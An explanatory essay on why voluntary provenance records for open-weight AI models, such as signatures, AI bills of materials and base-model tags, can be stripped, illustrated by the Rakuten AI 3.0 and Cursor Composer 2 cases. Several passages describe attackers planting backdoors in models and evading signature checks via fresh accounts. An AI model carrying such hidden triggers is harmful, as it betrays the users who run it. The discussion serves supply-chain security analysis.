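# Why voluntary provenance records fail against actors who strip them

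## How provenance records are attached to a released model and how they come off

The developer of an open-weight AI model lets anyone download its weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, alter it, and publish the altered version. The developer can also publish a provenance record with the weights, meaning any statement about who made the model and what they made it from. The record might be a cryptographic signature, a machine-readable list of what went into the model, or a line on the download page naming the model it was built from. These records are generally voluntary, so the next person to publish the model, or something built on it, can leave them out to hide where it came from.

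### Model hubs and derivative models

Most people get open weights from a model hub, a site that stores model files for download. Google (2025) names Kaggle and Hugging Face as popular choices. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) collected 2,942,466 public model records from Hugging Face for *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*. Each model on the site has its own repository, a folder with a version history. The repository holds the weights, a configuration file, usually a tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a language model reads) and, if the publisher writes one, a description page called a model card.

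Training from scratch takes a lot of computing power and expertise, so many developers start from somebody else's weights. The result is a derivative model. The hub's documentation, Hugging Face's *Model Cards*, distinguishes four kinds:

- a fine-tune, which someone has trained further on new data;
- an adapter, a small set of extra weights that runs on top of the parent's;
- a quantized version, with the weights rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on a smaller machine;
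- a merge, which combines two or more existing models.

A derivative of a model can have derivatives of its own. For example, a 4-bit copy of a merge of two fine-tunes is three steps from the original weights. The chain of parent models behind a file is called its lineage.

Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues (2025) point out in *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* that the team that trains a foundation model is generally not the team that deploys it, and that nothing on a hub indicates whether an upload matches what came out of training. Google is concerned about tampering between those stages. An attacker could alter the weights slightly, build in behaviour that appears only on certain inputs, or exploit the file format to insert code. Model signing defends against this attacker, who comes between an honest maker and a user who wants the maker's model, and who is a different sort of adversary from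 a republisher who wants to hide the maker.

### Signing a model, step by step

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, launched version 1.0 of its signing tool in April 2025 and formalised the signature format that June. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe the format. The tool comes from Sigstore, an open-source project that provides signing infrastructure for software generally. The procedure goes like this:

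1. **Hash each file.** A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, the digest. The same file always gives the same digest. Changing one bit gives a digest with no visible relation to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a matching digest. For very large files the tool can hash pieces separately.
2. **List the hashes in a manifest.** The manifest is a list of pairs, each giving a file's path and its digest.
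3. **Sign the manifest.** The publisher's private key produces a signature over the whole list, which anyone can check with the matching public key.
4. **Publish the signature beside the weights.** It goes into a small separate file, by default `model.sig`, so nobody has to alter the model's own format to make room for it.
5. **Verify after download.** The user gives the tool the folder, the signature and the identity they expect to find behind it. The tool checks the signature, hashes the files again and compares.

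For files $f_1,\dots,f_n$ at paths $p_1,\dots,p_n$ and hash function $H$, the manifest is $M = \{(p_i, H(f_i))\}$ and the signature is $\sigma = \mathrm{Sign}(sk, M)$, where $sk$ is the private key. Verification succeeds when $\sigma$ is valid for $M$ under the public key and each file on disk hashes to the value $M$ lists for its path. $M$ contains only paths and hashes, so it does not record where the files came from.

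Publishers sign a single list of the model's files instead of each file because users could otherwise mix signed files from different releases and every check would still pass, as Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains.

The specification lets the publisher sign with a bare key, a self-signed certificate, a company's existing certificate system, or Sigstore's "keyless" method. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* describes the keyless method, in which the publisher logs in through an identity provider and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. The signing event then goes into a public log, where a company can spot an insider releasing models in its name. The identity provider can be Google, GitHub or Microsoft, according to the manual for the tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025).

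In its walkthrough, Red Hat signs a copy of Granite 3.2 2B, a small language model from IBM, and verifies it successfully. It then deletes one configuration file, leaves the weights alone, and verifies again, and the tool reports "Signature mismatch". IBM signs Granite models itself, and in *Signature verification* it tells users to make sure that they have not added, removed or modified any file before they run the check. NVIDIA says in *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* that since March 2025 it has signed all the models it publishes in its own catalogue.

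Someone still has to carry out the fifth step. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that publishers do sign models, but that enforcement at download is still manual. A user who never runs the check still gets a working model.

### What a valid signature proves

A successful check shows that whoever controls the expected key or account signed this list of files, and that the files on disk are the ones on the list. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), divides the claims that a signed statement can carry into claims about integrity (this model has this digest), provenance (this process made it from these inputs) and other properties, such as a benchmark score. Each claim ends with the words "as attested by identity A". The cryptography shows only that A made the claim, so the user has to decide whether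 to believe A. If the claim turns out to be false, the user can trust A less next time.

A signature does not show that a model is safe, because a publisher who trains a backdoor into a model can still sign it. *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains* (Pearcy, 2025) cites a precedent from ordinary software, the SolarWinds attack, in which backdoored libraries went undetected for months partly because they carried a valid digital certificate.

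A signature does not prove ancestry either. In version 1.1.1 of the signing tool, the signed statement contains file paths and digests, and the developers intend to add model-card information later. The tool performs basic signing, the first of CoSAI's three levels of maturity. The second level, "signature chaining", would tie a derivative's signature to its parent's, but only if the derivative's publisher chose to make the link.

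Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examine the problem for quantized models. People who run models on their own machines typically run a quantized copy, not the weights the developer signed. A third party usually makes that copy and can sign it. This signature proves who made the file, but a dishonest quantizer can sign a backdoored file just as validly, and no signature links the quantized file to the developer's release.

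Quantization is the easiest case for proving descent, since a checker can in principle repeat the rounding on the parent's weights and check whether the bytes match. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories in GGUF, a common file format for quantized models, and found a file they could assess in 198. None of the 198 recorded the build environment (compiler, processor type, floating-point settings), so none met the standard for an independent rebuild from recorded inputs. Liu and Tsai then tried to reproduce files from four repositories that did disclose their inputs. The model cards alone were not enough to reproduce any of the files in the most common 4-bit format. After Liu and Tsai supplied two settings that the cards omitted, seven of eight target files matched bit for bit on standard x86 processors.

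That result helps anyone who wants to confirm a model's stated parent. The check requires a stated or guessed parent and enough of the recipe. A fine-tune would be harder to replay because the checker would also need the training data and the run's settings.

### Bills of materials and the base-model tag

A model's ancestry goes into other records, such as an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software used to build an AI model or system. The AIBOM extends the software bill of materials, which companies use, for example, to find which of their products contain a library with a newly discovered flaw. Two established software formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, now have fields for AI.

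CycloneDX's *AI models and model cards* gives a sample record for a fictional text-to-speech model. The record lists the model's publisher, name, version, task, architecture, training dataset, error rate, known limitations and ethical considerations. Its `pedigree.ancestors` field names the parent model, "base-phoneme-model" version 0.9.0, and links to that model's own record. If every publisher filled in this field, a reader could trace a model's lineage one record at a time.

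Neither CycloneDX nor SPDX does much to ensure that a record names the model's parent, since a record without one can satisfy the requirements of either format. Erfan and colleagues describe CycloneDX's required fields as covering the minimal structure for identifying a model. The AI-specific conformance rules in SPDX's *AI* profile require only a declared licence, which the model's author states, and a concluded licence, which whoever prepares the record judges to apply.

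Some publishers write these records by hand and others generate them. The generator that Erfan and colleagues used, from the security organisation OWASP, takes a model's Hugging Face identifier, collects what it can find in the repository's metadata, model card and configuration, and writes a CycloneDX file. If the publisher never named a parent model, the tool has none to copy. Automatic AIBOMs of this kind organise what the publisher chose to disclose but do not fill in missing information.

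Nobody has to check the entries in a provenance record. Sharif, in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, notes that CycloneDX and SPDX document lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) calls unverified model cards "self-declared statements rather than verifiable evidence" and proposes a training platform that acts as a neutral observer. The platform takes in the base model and the data, runs the training itself, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AIBOM. For a model trained there, this is much better evidence of ancestry than a model card. But the prototype handles only classification and regression tasks in one software framework, and it does not let developers run their own code. A developer who wants to hide a model's ancestry can also train it somewhere else.

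The provenance record that most visitors to Hugging Face will see is the base-model tag, a line in the metadata at the top of a model card. It consists of `base_model:` followed by the parent's name on the hub, or by several names for a merge. The hub displays the parent on the model's page and lets users search for all models that list it as their parent. It also infers whether the model is a fine-tune, adapter, quantization or merge, unless the publisher specifies this. Publishers enter the tag by hand or through software that adds metadata at upload.

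Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* marks the tag as optional, and the company's *Building a model card* says publishers do not need a model card at all.

Many publishers omit the base_model tag for ordinary reasons. A Hugging Face employee, julien-c, in *[metadata] Also specify base_model here to display in the hub UI*, suggested the tag to bartowski, who publishes quantized models. Bartowski liked the idea and promised to include the tag from then on. Another employee, davanstrien, in *Add base_model metadata*, proposed adding it to another publisher's model, and the publisher accepted the change. Both publishers had just left the field blank, and neither exchange suggests that they were hiding a parent model.

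### What happens when someone else republishes the model

Suppose publisher A releases a language model. The repository contains a weights file, a configuration file, a tokenizer, a model card and a signature file, `model.sig`. Publisher B downloads the folder and successfully verifies the signature. B then fine-tunes the model on new data and uploads the result under a new name.

Fine-tuning has changed the weights file and therefore its digest. If B leaves A's `model.sig` in the folder, a user who verifies against it will get the same kind of error that Red Hat got by deleting a file. The tool can't tell an honest fine-tune from sabotage, because in both cases the files no longer match A's list. So B has a good reason to drop A's signature even if B has nothing to hide. CoSAI advises whoever modifies a model to attach a new signature. If B does, users who verify the upload against B's identity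 will see the check succeed and learn that B published these files.

Nothing in the upload refers to A unless B puts it there. B could fill in the base-model tag, list A's model as an ancestor in an AIBOM, or thank A in the model card. B could also do none of this, or name the wrong parent. If B did not change the tokenizer and configuration files, they may still match A's digests, but this is weak evidence because unrelated projects can share such files. Any other surviving trace of A's model is in the weights themselves, but their digest can't reveal it, because hash functions are designed not to give similar files similar digests. A fine-tune that changed the weights very little matches A's manifest no better than a model trained from scratch.

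Stripping means republishing a model, or a derivative of it, without the provenance record it came with, whether on purpose or through neglect. The ordinary case is a fine-tune, where there is hardly anything to remove. The original signature stopped applying when the weights changed, and the other records exist only if whoever publishes the fine-tune writes them again.

If B skips the fine-tuning and uploads A's files unchanged under a new name, without `model.sig`, the weights still have the digest that A signed. Anyone who has A's manifest can therefore show that B's weights are identical to A's. If B has written a new model card, verification of the whole folder will fail, but the weights will still match their own entry in the manifest. However, someone must first suspect that the model is A's and find A's manifest, since B's page doesn't name the source. B can also prevent the match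 by changing a single weight, which would make no difference that a user could notice.

Signing therefore protects A much better against someone passing off another model as A's than against B passing off A's model as its own. CoSAI counts the first protection as a benefit for producers who sign everything. An impostor would need A's key or account to get around it, but B needs only its own key to sign A's model as B's work.

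Records can also disappear from a model that nobody has modified. ralphbean's GitHub proposal for organising these records, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, describes a model moving from its maker's workstation to Hugging Face and then to a company's internal registry, gathering signatures, a bill of materials and test results on the way. The company's security team adds its own signature and may keep "all, some, or none" of the earlier records. The team can drop records in good faith, because it has checked the model and its colleagues trust the team.

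In *OMS model signature and other attestations*, ralphbean rejects a design in which A's signature would also cover the other records, so that deleting the AIBOM would break the check. Records accumulate after release, and if the signature covered a shared file of records, adding a security scan to that file would invalidate A's signature on the model. The proposal instead leaves it to users to reject any model that lacks, say, an AIBOM signed by a particular party. That seems a reasonable engineering choice, but it means that someone can delete the AIBOM from A's release and A's signature will still verify. Even under the stricter design, they could delete the signature along with the AIBOM.

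All of these checks compare a model with a record that somebody has supplied. A signature check detects a change of even one bit in a signed file, but nobody can run it once the signature has been deleted. A record can therefore prove that a particular party made a particular claim about particular files and, in the best case, such as a quantization that someone can repeat, that the claim is true. A missing record does not prove anything by itself, because Bartowski's quantized models from before the tag, a model that a student trained from scratch and never thought to sign, and a fine-tune whose publisher deliberately hides its parent can all reach the user as a folder of working weights with no parent named.

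## The case that voluntary records fail against anyone who wants deniability

Because a missing record proves nothing by itself, a publisher who uploads a model without one has deniability, meaning that they can deny the model's origin, or their own part in releasing it, because no record ties them together. The argument that voluntary records can't prevent this goes as follows:

1. Keeping a provenance record is optional.
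2. Removing the record costs almost nothing and leaves the model's abilities intact.
3. Publishers with something to hide gain the most from removing it.
4. So the records that exist come mostly from publishers who least needed watching.
5. The purpose of provenance records is to keep watch on the publishers who do need it.
6. So voluntary records fail.

Premise 1 holds for signatures, bills of materials and the base-model tag, since Hugging Face accepts uploads without any of them. Licence notices are a partial exception. The MIT licence, a common open-source licence, lets people use, change and sell the work provided they keep its copyright notice. A republisher who drops the notice breaks the licence, whereas no rule forbids dropping a signature. But the notice is only a text file, and the model runs without it. Licence terms also tend to get lost as people build derivatives of derivatives.

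Premise 2 contains two claims. The first is that someone can delete the signature and the model card without changing the model's answers, which is easy to verify. The second is that users will download the model anyway. If most users refused models with no record, a publisher who deleted the record would lose most of its audience, however easy the deletion was.

Premise 3 is nearly a truism, but it takes a specific form in the AI industry. VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* argues that AI companies currently have an incentive to obscure whose model they built on, especially when that model is Chinese.

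Step 4 must show that publishers with something to hide keep records much less often than the rest. Showing that most records come from publishers with nothing to hide isn't enough, because most publishers have nothing to hide and this would be true even if everyone kept records at the same rate. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that 100 out of 1,000 publishers want to hide a parent model. If 40% of the other 900 name their parent in a record, and 5% of the 100 do, there will be 365 records, and an inspector who reads them all will find 5 of the 100 publishers they are looking for.

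The premises also leave something out, which is the chance that somebody identifies the parent without any record. A publisher who thinks only of its own interests will remove the record when

$$(1-d)\,g > c + d\,\ell$$

Here $g$ is what the publisher gains while the origin stays hidden, and $c$ is what it loses by removing the record, including any users who leave. $d$ is the probability that somebody finds the origin anyway, and $\ell$ is the extra damage if that happens, compared with naming the parent at the start. In these terms, premise 2 is that $c$ is close to zero, and premise 3 is that $g$ is large for some publishers. Neither is a reason to think that $d$ is small. If $d$ is close to 1, even a publisher with a large $g$ does better to name the parent.

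People who defend voluntary records have three main replies, and each reply rejects a different premise:

- Some say that unsigned models will become suspect once most reputable publishers sign. They reject premise 2, because $c$ would then include all the users who avoid unsigned models.
- Some say that model hubs can require records. They reject premise 1. A publisher on such a hub could then hide a parent only by lying about it or by going to another site.
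- Some say that records exist mainly to protect downstream users, the people who run a model or build on it and want to know what it contains. They can accept everything up to step 4, and they reject premise 5.

### Three ways to publish a model without its origin

"Removing the record" can mean several things. Suppose again that publisher B has taken a model from publisher A and wants to release it, or a fine-tune of it, without A's name.

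| Route | What B does | What a signature check finds | What B can say if someone identifies A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Uploads the model with no signature and no parent named | Nothing to check | That it forgot |
| Replacement | Adds its own model card, licence and signature in place of A's | A valid signature from B | That everything it wrote was true |
| False record | Opens a new account and signs a statement that names the wrong parent, or none | A valid signature from an unfamiliar account | Nothing, but nobody knows who B is |

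Omission and replacement often happen together, and replacement can be hard to distinguish from good practice. An honest fine-tuner who follows CoSAI's advice to re-sign may upload a folder that carries only their own signature, and so may a publisher who is hiding the parent. The honest fine-tuner's folder would differ only by one line naming A's model, which they may have forgotten to write.

Signing a false record takes slightly more work. B can type any name into the ancestor field of an AI bill of materials and sign the file, and the signature will verify. If B uses Sigstore's keyless method, the public log would help an investigator who already had a reason to look at B's account, though B could have opened the account that morning.

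A false record also has a drawback for B that silence doesn't, because it makes a specific claim that someone may later disprove, and the signature then shows that B's account made it. A publisher with a reputation to protect should therefore prefer omission or replacement, but one who plans to abandon the account has little reason to care.

### Rakuten AI 3.0

On 17 March 2026 the Japanese e-commerce group Rakuten released Rakuten AI 3.0, a language model with about 700 billion parameters, on Hugging Face under the Apache 2.0 licence. In a press release, Rakuten (2026) described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. The company developed it under GENIAC, a Japanese government programme that supports AI development and paid part of the training cost. Rakuten said in the release that it had developed the model by "leveraging the best from the open source community" and building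 on its own data, engineering and research. It did not say whose model, if anyone's, it had started from. The text of the model card repeats the phrase about open source, names Rakuten Group as the developer and gives the size as 671 billion parameters, but does not name a parent model.

Readers found DeepSeek's name in the Rakuten AI 3.0 repository within a day. King of Computer Media's *Rakuten Group Releases Powerful Japanese-Made Rakuten AI 3.0 Open-Source Model* (2026), a report on a Taiwanese technology site, quotes two entries from the model's configuration file, which give the model type as `deepseek_v3` and the architecture as `DeepseekV3ForCausalLM`. DeepSeek V3 is an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. According to the same report, the other settings match too. Both models have 61 layers and a hidden size (the length of the list of numbers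 each layer passes to the next) of 7,168, and DeepSeek V3 also has 671 billion parameters.

These entries are in the file because software such as SGLang, the server Rakuten recommends for running the model, needs them to choose the code that matches the weights. They are good evidence of the model's architecture, meaning the layout of its layers and connections, but they do not prove on their own that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's weights. A developer with enough computing power could train new weights in the same published architecture and end up with the same entries. Telling the two cases apart requires comparing the weights themselves, as critics of Huawei did in 2025 when they said it had built a Pangu model from Alibaba's Qwen, a claim Huawei denied.

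In Rakuten's case, a fine-tune of DeepSeek V3 is still the much more likely explanation. Rakuten described the model as fine-tuned and credited open-source work in its press release. If it had trained 671 billion parameters from scratch, it would presumably have said so.

A more serious allegation concerns the licence. King of Computer Media reports that Rakuten replaced DeepSeek's MIT licence file with the Apache 2.0 licence and, after public criticism, added a NOTICE file acknowledging DeepSeek's copyright. The Chinese outlet 字母榜 gives the same account in *中国模型，全球底座* (2026). If they are right, the NOTICE file is better evidence of the model's parent than the configuration file, because it comes close to an admission. But both are secondary reports with a mocking tone, and they may well be based on the same social media posts.

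磯野 and 熊谷 (2026) are more cautious. In *日本と ASEAN・グローバルサウスが構築すべき非覇権型 AI協力の枠組み*, a policy brief from Japan's Institute of Developing Economies, they write that press reports pointed to the possible use of a Chinese open-weight model and that the lack of transparency drew criticism. They add that companies' loose use of the term "domestic AI" damaged trust in the whole industry. They do not mention the licence file, so its removal is best treated as an allegation by two technology outlets.

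Even if the allegation is accurate, "removed" could describe either of two actions that would produce the same folder. An employee might have deleted the file to get rid of DeepSeek's name, or might have created a new repository with the company's usual licence and never copied the old licence across.

Rakuten had been more open about its earlier models. The description of RakutenAI-7B in NVIDIA's catalogue names Mistral-7B-v0.1, from the French company Mistral, as the starting point. In the model card for its next model, RakutenAI-2.0-8x7B, Rakuten stated that the model derives from RakutenAI-7B and tagged RakutenAI-7B as the base model. A reader could trace the 2.0 model back to Mistral in two steps. King of Computer Media quotes a Japanese AI researcher, umiyuki, who asked why Rakuten had been plain about Mistral and was now vague. The contrast makes it more likely that someone at Rakuten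 knew how to credit a parent model, but it doesn't show that anyone decided to leave the credit out, since different people may have prepared the later release.

King of Computer Media reported that Rakuten had made no public statement on the matter by 20 March. Rakuten did edit its press release after the launch, updating some benchmark scores for two competing models at 10:00 on 18 March, according to a note in the release. The release still does not name DeepSeek.

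### Cursor's Composer 2

On 19 March 2026, two days after Rakuten's release, the American company Cursor launched Composer 2, a model for its AI coding editor. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that the launch post described the model as "frontier-level" at coding and gave prices and benchmark scores, but did not identify the model Cursor had started from.

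Unlike Rakuten, Cursor sells access to its model, Composer 2, without publishing the weights. Customers send requests to a server, so they have no repository where they could read a configuration file or would expect a base-model tag. Outsiders therefore have less evidence of the model's origin than they would with an open-weight release, and Cursor had fewer records to strip.

A developer who goes by Fynn on the social network X found the parent model within hours, VentureBeat reports. Fynn used a debug proxy, a program on the user's own computer that relays an application's internet traffic and lets the user read it. One of Cursor's requests contained the model identifier `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Anysphere makes Cursor, "kimi-k2p5" is Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, a form of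 further training. Fynn commented that Cursor should "at least rename the model ID", and the post got 2.6 million views.

The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits employees of Kimi's developer with the discovery. VentureBeat's version is more detailed, and eWeek also says users spotted the references.

Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice-president of developer education, confirmed the Kimi connection within hours. He said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing power that went into Composer 2, and Cursor's own training for the rest. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, said that "it was a miss to not mention the Kimi base" and that Cursor would fix this for its next model.

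In a statement of 20 March, which Willison (2026) reproduces, Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided the foundation. It also said that Cursor used the model through Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership". That answers the accusation that Cursor had taken the model without permission. Disclosure is a separate issue, because Cursor had not told its customers, and Moonshot couldn't authorise anything on their behalf.

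Robinson's point about computing power is relevant to how much of Composer 2 is Cursor's own work, but customers may want the parent's name for other reasons. VentureBeat points out that some companies and governments need to know where their software comes from for compliance and security. A customer would want to know about any backdoor planted in the parent, whether the parent accounted for a quarter of the computing power or nine tenths.

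The Decoder thinks Cursor most likely left Kimi out because naming it would have meant conceding that Cursor could not build a frontier model of its own, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. VentureBeat suggests the same motive, given that investors had valued Cursor at $29.3 billion, and adds that having a Chinese supplier was politically awkward. These are journalists' inferences, and the technical details don't settle whether the omission was deliberate. Cursor's previous model, Composer 1.5, had blocked the kind of interception that Fynn used, and Cursor blocked it again soon after the discovery, but a company might do that for ordinary security reasons. Anyone determined to hide Kimi would probably not have left "kimi" in the identifier. Sanger said the omission was an oversight, which is consistent with these details, although a company that had kept quiet on purpose might say the same.

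### Why both origins came out so quickly

In both cases the public learned the likely parent's name within about a day. That counts against at least the strong version of the argument, in which anyone who leaves out a record gets deniability.

But voluntary records had no part in either discovery. One person read a configuration file, and another read network traffic. The two cases support the claim that voluntary records do not expose a publisher who leaves them out, but they count against the claim that leaving them out is enough to stay hidden.

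A more careful publisher would have removed the labels that gave these two away. Cursor could have done this by changing one string of text, as Fynn pointed out, or by keeping the block it already had for Composer 1.5.

Rakuten would have had more to do, because standard software uses its label, the architecture name in the configuration file, to recognise the model. A publisher that changes this name has to supply its own code for running the model, and users have to be willing to run that code. This might put off some users, but supplying the code is trivial compared with fine-tuning a model of that size. Rakuten's instructions for starting the model already include a setting that permits code from the repository to run.

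The number of layers and the hidden size are harder to disguise because anyone who downloads the weights can work them out from the weights' shape, whatever the configuration file contains. To change them, a publisher would have to alter the model itself, for instance by adding layers, and then probably train it further to repair the damage. But matching shapes, like the entries in Rakuten's configuration file, indicate only a shared architecture.

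In a more recent case, readers recognised a model's base from its size. In early September 2026, a post on X promoted HUMAIN M3, a model from a company backed by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, as "100% Saudi". 新智元's *惊天大瓜！中东土豪发纯血大模型，背后底座竟是MiniMax？* (2026) reports that readers noticed that same night that its parameter counts, 428 billion in total and 23 billion used at a time, matched those of MiniMax M3, a Chinese open-weight model from June. The person who had posted the claim then confirmed that MiniMax M3 was the base.

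HUMAIN probably wasn't hiding anything. 字母榜 treats the "100% Saudi" line as an official claim, but 新智元 attributes it to a Saudi internet user. Liu (2026) reports in *Saudi firm launches LLM based on Chinese AI model* that the company's announcement on 3 September described the model as part of the MiniMax-M3 lineage. The readers' method would have worked just as well if the company had not disclosed the lineage. HUMAIN could easily have defeated it by not advertising the parameter counts, although anyone could have counted the parameters once the company published the weights.

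Something similar had happened in India, where the press called Alpie, a model from the company 169Pi, "India's DeepSeek". According to 字母榜, the development documentation showed that Alpie was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a model DeepSeek had already published. The people writing about Alpie either hadn't read the documentation or hadn't mentioned the parent model it named.

All of these models also attracted unusual attention. Rakuten had claimed a national record and taken public money. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, reports that Cursor has more than a million daily users. HUMAIN's backers include a government. Crowds of strangers hoping to embarrass somebody will read the configuration files of hardly any other models on Hugging Face. If a small company had uploaded Rakuten's folder without a press release, `deepseek_v3` might still be there, unnoticed.

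It is hard to estimate $d$, the chance that somebody finds a hidden parent, from news reports, because nobody reports on a model whose hidden parent hasn't been identified. Two fast discoveries could mean that there were two hidden parents and people found both, or that there were 200 and people found 1%. News reports also make discovery look faster than it is, because a parent that takes five years to find isn't in them yet. One better method would be to sample models without regard to suspicion and test their weights against those of possible parents.

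### Careless, embarrassed and malicious publishers

The force of the argument depends on who has left out the record.

**Careless publishers** have nothing to hide. Bartowski, for example, left the base-model tag blank until someone suggested filling it in. Premise 3 is false of such people, because they gain nothing from the gap beyond a minute of saved work. The hub can do something about their missing records, perhaps with just a reminder or with software that fills in the tag at upload. The argument about deniability mostly doesn't apply to them, though their blank pages make deliberate omissions harder to spot.

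**Commercially embarrassed publishers** want customers to know who made the product but would rather not discuss which model they built it from. Rakuten and Cursor may belong here, though the evidence doesn't rule out carelessness in either case. Such a company publishes under its own name, so it can't disappear if someone identifies the parent model. Signing a claim to have trained the model from scratch would be risky, because critics could later use the signature to prove the company lied. Leaving out the parent model, or publishing a model card that is accurate but incomplete, is much less risky.

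The argument holds for such a company only until somebody asks about provenance. The company then has to tell the truth, lie or stay silent in public, and Cursor told the truth within hours.

Whether a company gains by staying silent depends heavily on how much it loses if the truth comes out late. eWeek notes that the disclosure changed neither Composer 2's price nor its focus on coding, and the supplier was openly pleased. Suppose that $c$ is zero and that the damage from a late discovery, $\ell$, is a quarter of the gain $g$ from keeping quiet. Silence is then the better choice whenever $d$ is below 0.8. A company that expected strangers to find the parent three times out of four would still do better, by its own reckoning, to say nothing. Even quick discovery may therefore not deter this kind of publisher unless it is close to certain or does more damage.

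How much a publisher gains from silence also depends on its audience. 字母榜 recounts that Singapore's national AI programme switched the base of its SEA-LION project from Meta's Llama to Alibaba's Qwen and called the result Qwen-SEA-LION-v4, naming its Chinese parent model. A publisher whose users don't mind where a model comes from has no reason to hide its origin, and may even benefit from a well-known parent. Premise 3 therefore applies to fewer companies than the Rakuten and Cursor stories might suggest.

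**Malicious publishers**, such as someone who plants a backdoor in a popular model and wants people to install it, may not want to hide the parent model. A correct base-model tag would put their upload in the hub's list of that model's derivatives, where users look for a quantized or fine-tuned copy. They need to hide their own part in the release. Checking that the tag is present therefore won't catch them, and neither will checking that the signature is valid, since they can sign from a new account.

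The argument holds almost completely for these people. If somebody finds the backdoor, they abandon the account, so $\ell$ is close to zero. They also have strong reason to remove the kind of leftover label that exposed the other two, though some will be too hurried or unskilled to do it properly. Their main difficulty is that a new account has no reputation. Users who run only models signed by publishers they already know will never open the file, so the attack depends on how many users are willing to install an unsigned model or one from a stranger.

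## The reply that unsigned models will become suspect by default

The first reply is that stripping provenance records will remain easy but will no longer benefit those who do it. Once honest publishers routinely sign their models, users will suspect that the publisher of an unsigned model has something to hide.

According to this reply, publishers with good models will sign out of self-interest, to set themselves apart, and each one that signs makes those that stay silent look worse. Economists call this process unraveling. Under the right conditions, it continues until even the seller with the worst product gains nothing by staying silent.

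### How unraveling works

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, asks what a seller will reveal if he can stay silent but cannot lie. In his example, a seller has a box that holds between 0 and 100 apples. Buyers can't see inside, but they know that the seller has counted. If he says nothing, they can conclude that the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". If he says "at least six", they can conclude that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have said seven. Knowing that buyers reason like this, the seller gives the true number. Grossman shows that this holds even for a monopolist who will never meet the same customer again, the case where misleading people is most tempting.

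Milgrom (1981, *Good News and Bad News*) gets the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal any of them but cannot misreport them. The buyer adopts what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism" and assumes that the salesman withholds information only if it is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

Milgrom's proof is short. Let $\theta$ be the product's quality, $x$ the salesman's data and $r(x)$ what he reports. He can always choose to report everything, so he will never make a report that leaves the buyer with a lower opinion than the full truth would:

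$$\mathbb{E}[\theta \mid x] \le \mathbb{E}[\theta \mid r(x)] \quad \text{for every } x$$

But a buyer who understands the salesman's strategy is right on average, so both sides of the inequality have the same average, $\mathbb{E}[\theta]$. If the right side were larger for some products, it would have to be smaller for others, which the inequality rules out. The two sides are therefore equal, and the salesman gains nothing by concealment.

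Suppose, again with invented numbers, that four publishers release models worth 100, 70, 40 and 10 to a fully informed user. Each publisher gains whatever users believe its model is worth, and each can prove the true value with a free record.

1. At first nobody discloses. Users can't tell the models apart and value each at the average, 55. The publishers of the 100 and 70 models do better by disclosing, so they disclose.
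2. The silent models are now worth 40 and 10, and users value a silent model at 25. The publisher of the 40 model discloses.
3. Only the worst model is left, so silence now means 10. Its publisher gains nothing by staying silent.

Now suppose disclosure costs 20. The best publisher discloses because it keeps 80, more than the 55 it would get by staying silent. The other three models average 40, so the publisher of the 70 model also discloses and keeps 50. The last two average 25. The publisher of the 40 model would keep only 20 by disclosing, so it stays silent, as does the publisher of the 10 model. Users value both models at 25, so the worst publisher gets two and a half times what its model is worth.

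The publisher of the model worth 40 stays silent only because users give unsigned models the benefit of the doubt. If users had assumed the worst from the start, silence would bring in 10, and the publisher would rather pay 20 to disclose and keep the other 20. Both outcomes are stable at this cost, so users' initial beliefs determine which one occurs. A warning that changed those beliefs could therefore help even if disclosure became no cheaper. Once disclosure costs more than 30, the publisher will stay silent however suspicious users are.

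Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concludes that a free market produces more disclosure than is best for society, but he warns that this may depend on his assumption that sellers cannot misrepresent their products.

### Whether model releases meet the conditions

Unraveling needs four conditions. Users must be able to verify the records, disclosure must take little money or effort, users must know that the publisher has the information, and they must be sceptical when the publisher doesn't disclose it.

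Only some claims about a model can be verified. Grossman is writing about claims that a third party can check afterwards at negligible cost, such as a diamond's weight, as opposed to a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world. A model's signature is as easy to check as a diamond's weight, but the name of its parent model is usually harder to check, except for some quantized copies.

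A norm of signing would therefore push honest publishers to identify themselves, but it would not push anyone to name the model they built on. If Rakuten had signed Rakuten AI 3.0 with its own key, the model would have counted as signed without any mention of DeepSeek.

Defenders of the reply could propose that users distrust any model whose publisher has not signed a statement that either names the parent model or says there is none. A company hiding a parent would then have to either withhold the statement and look suspicious or sign a lie that someone may later expose. This is a much better reply than one that requires only a signature, at least against companies that publish under their own names.

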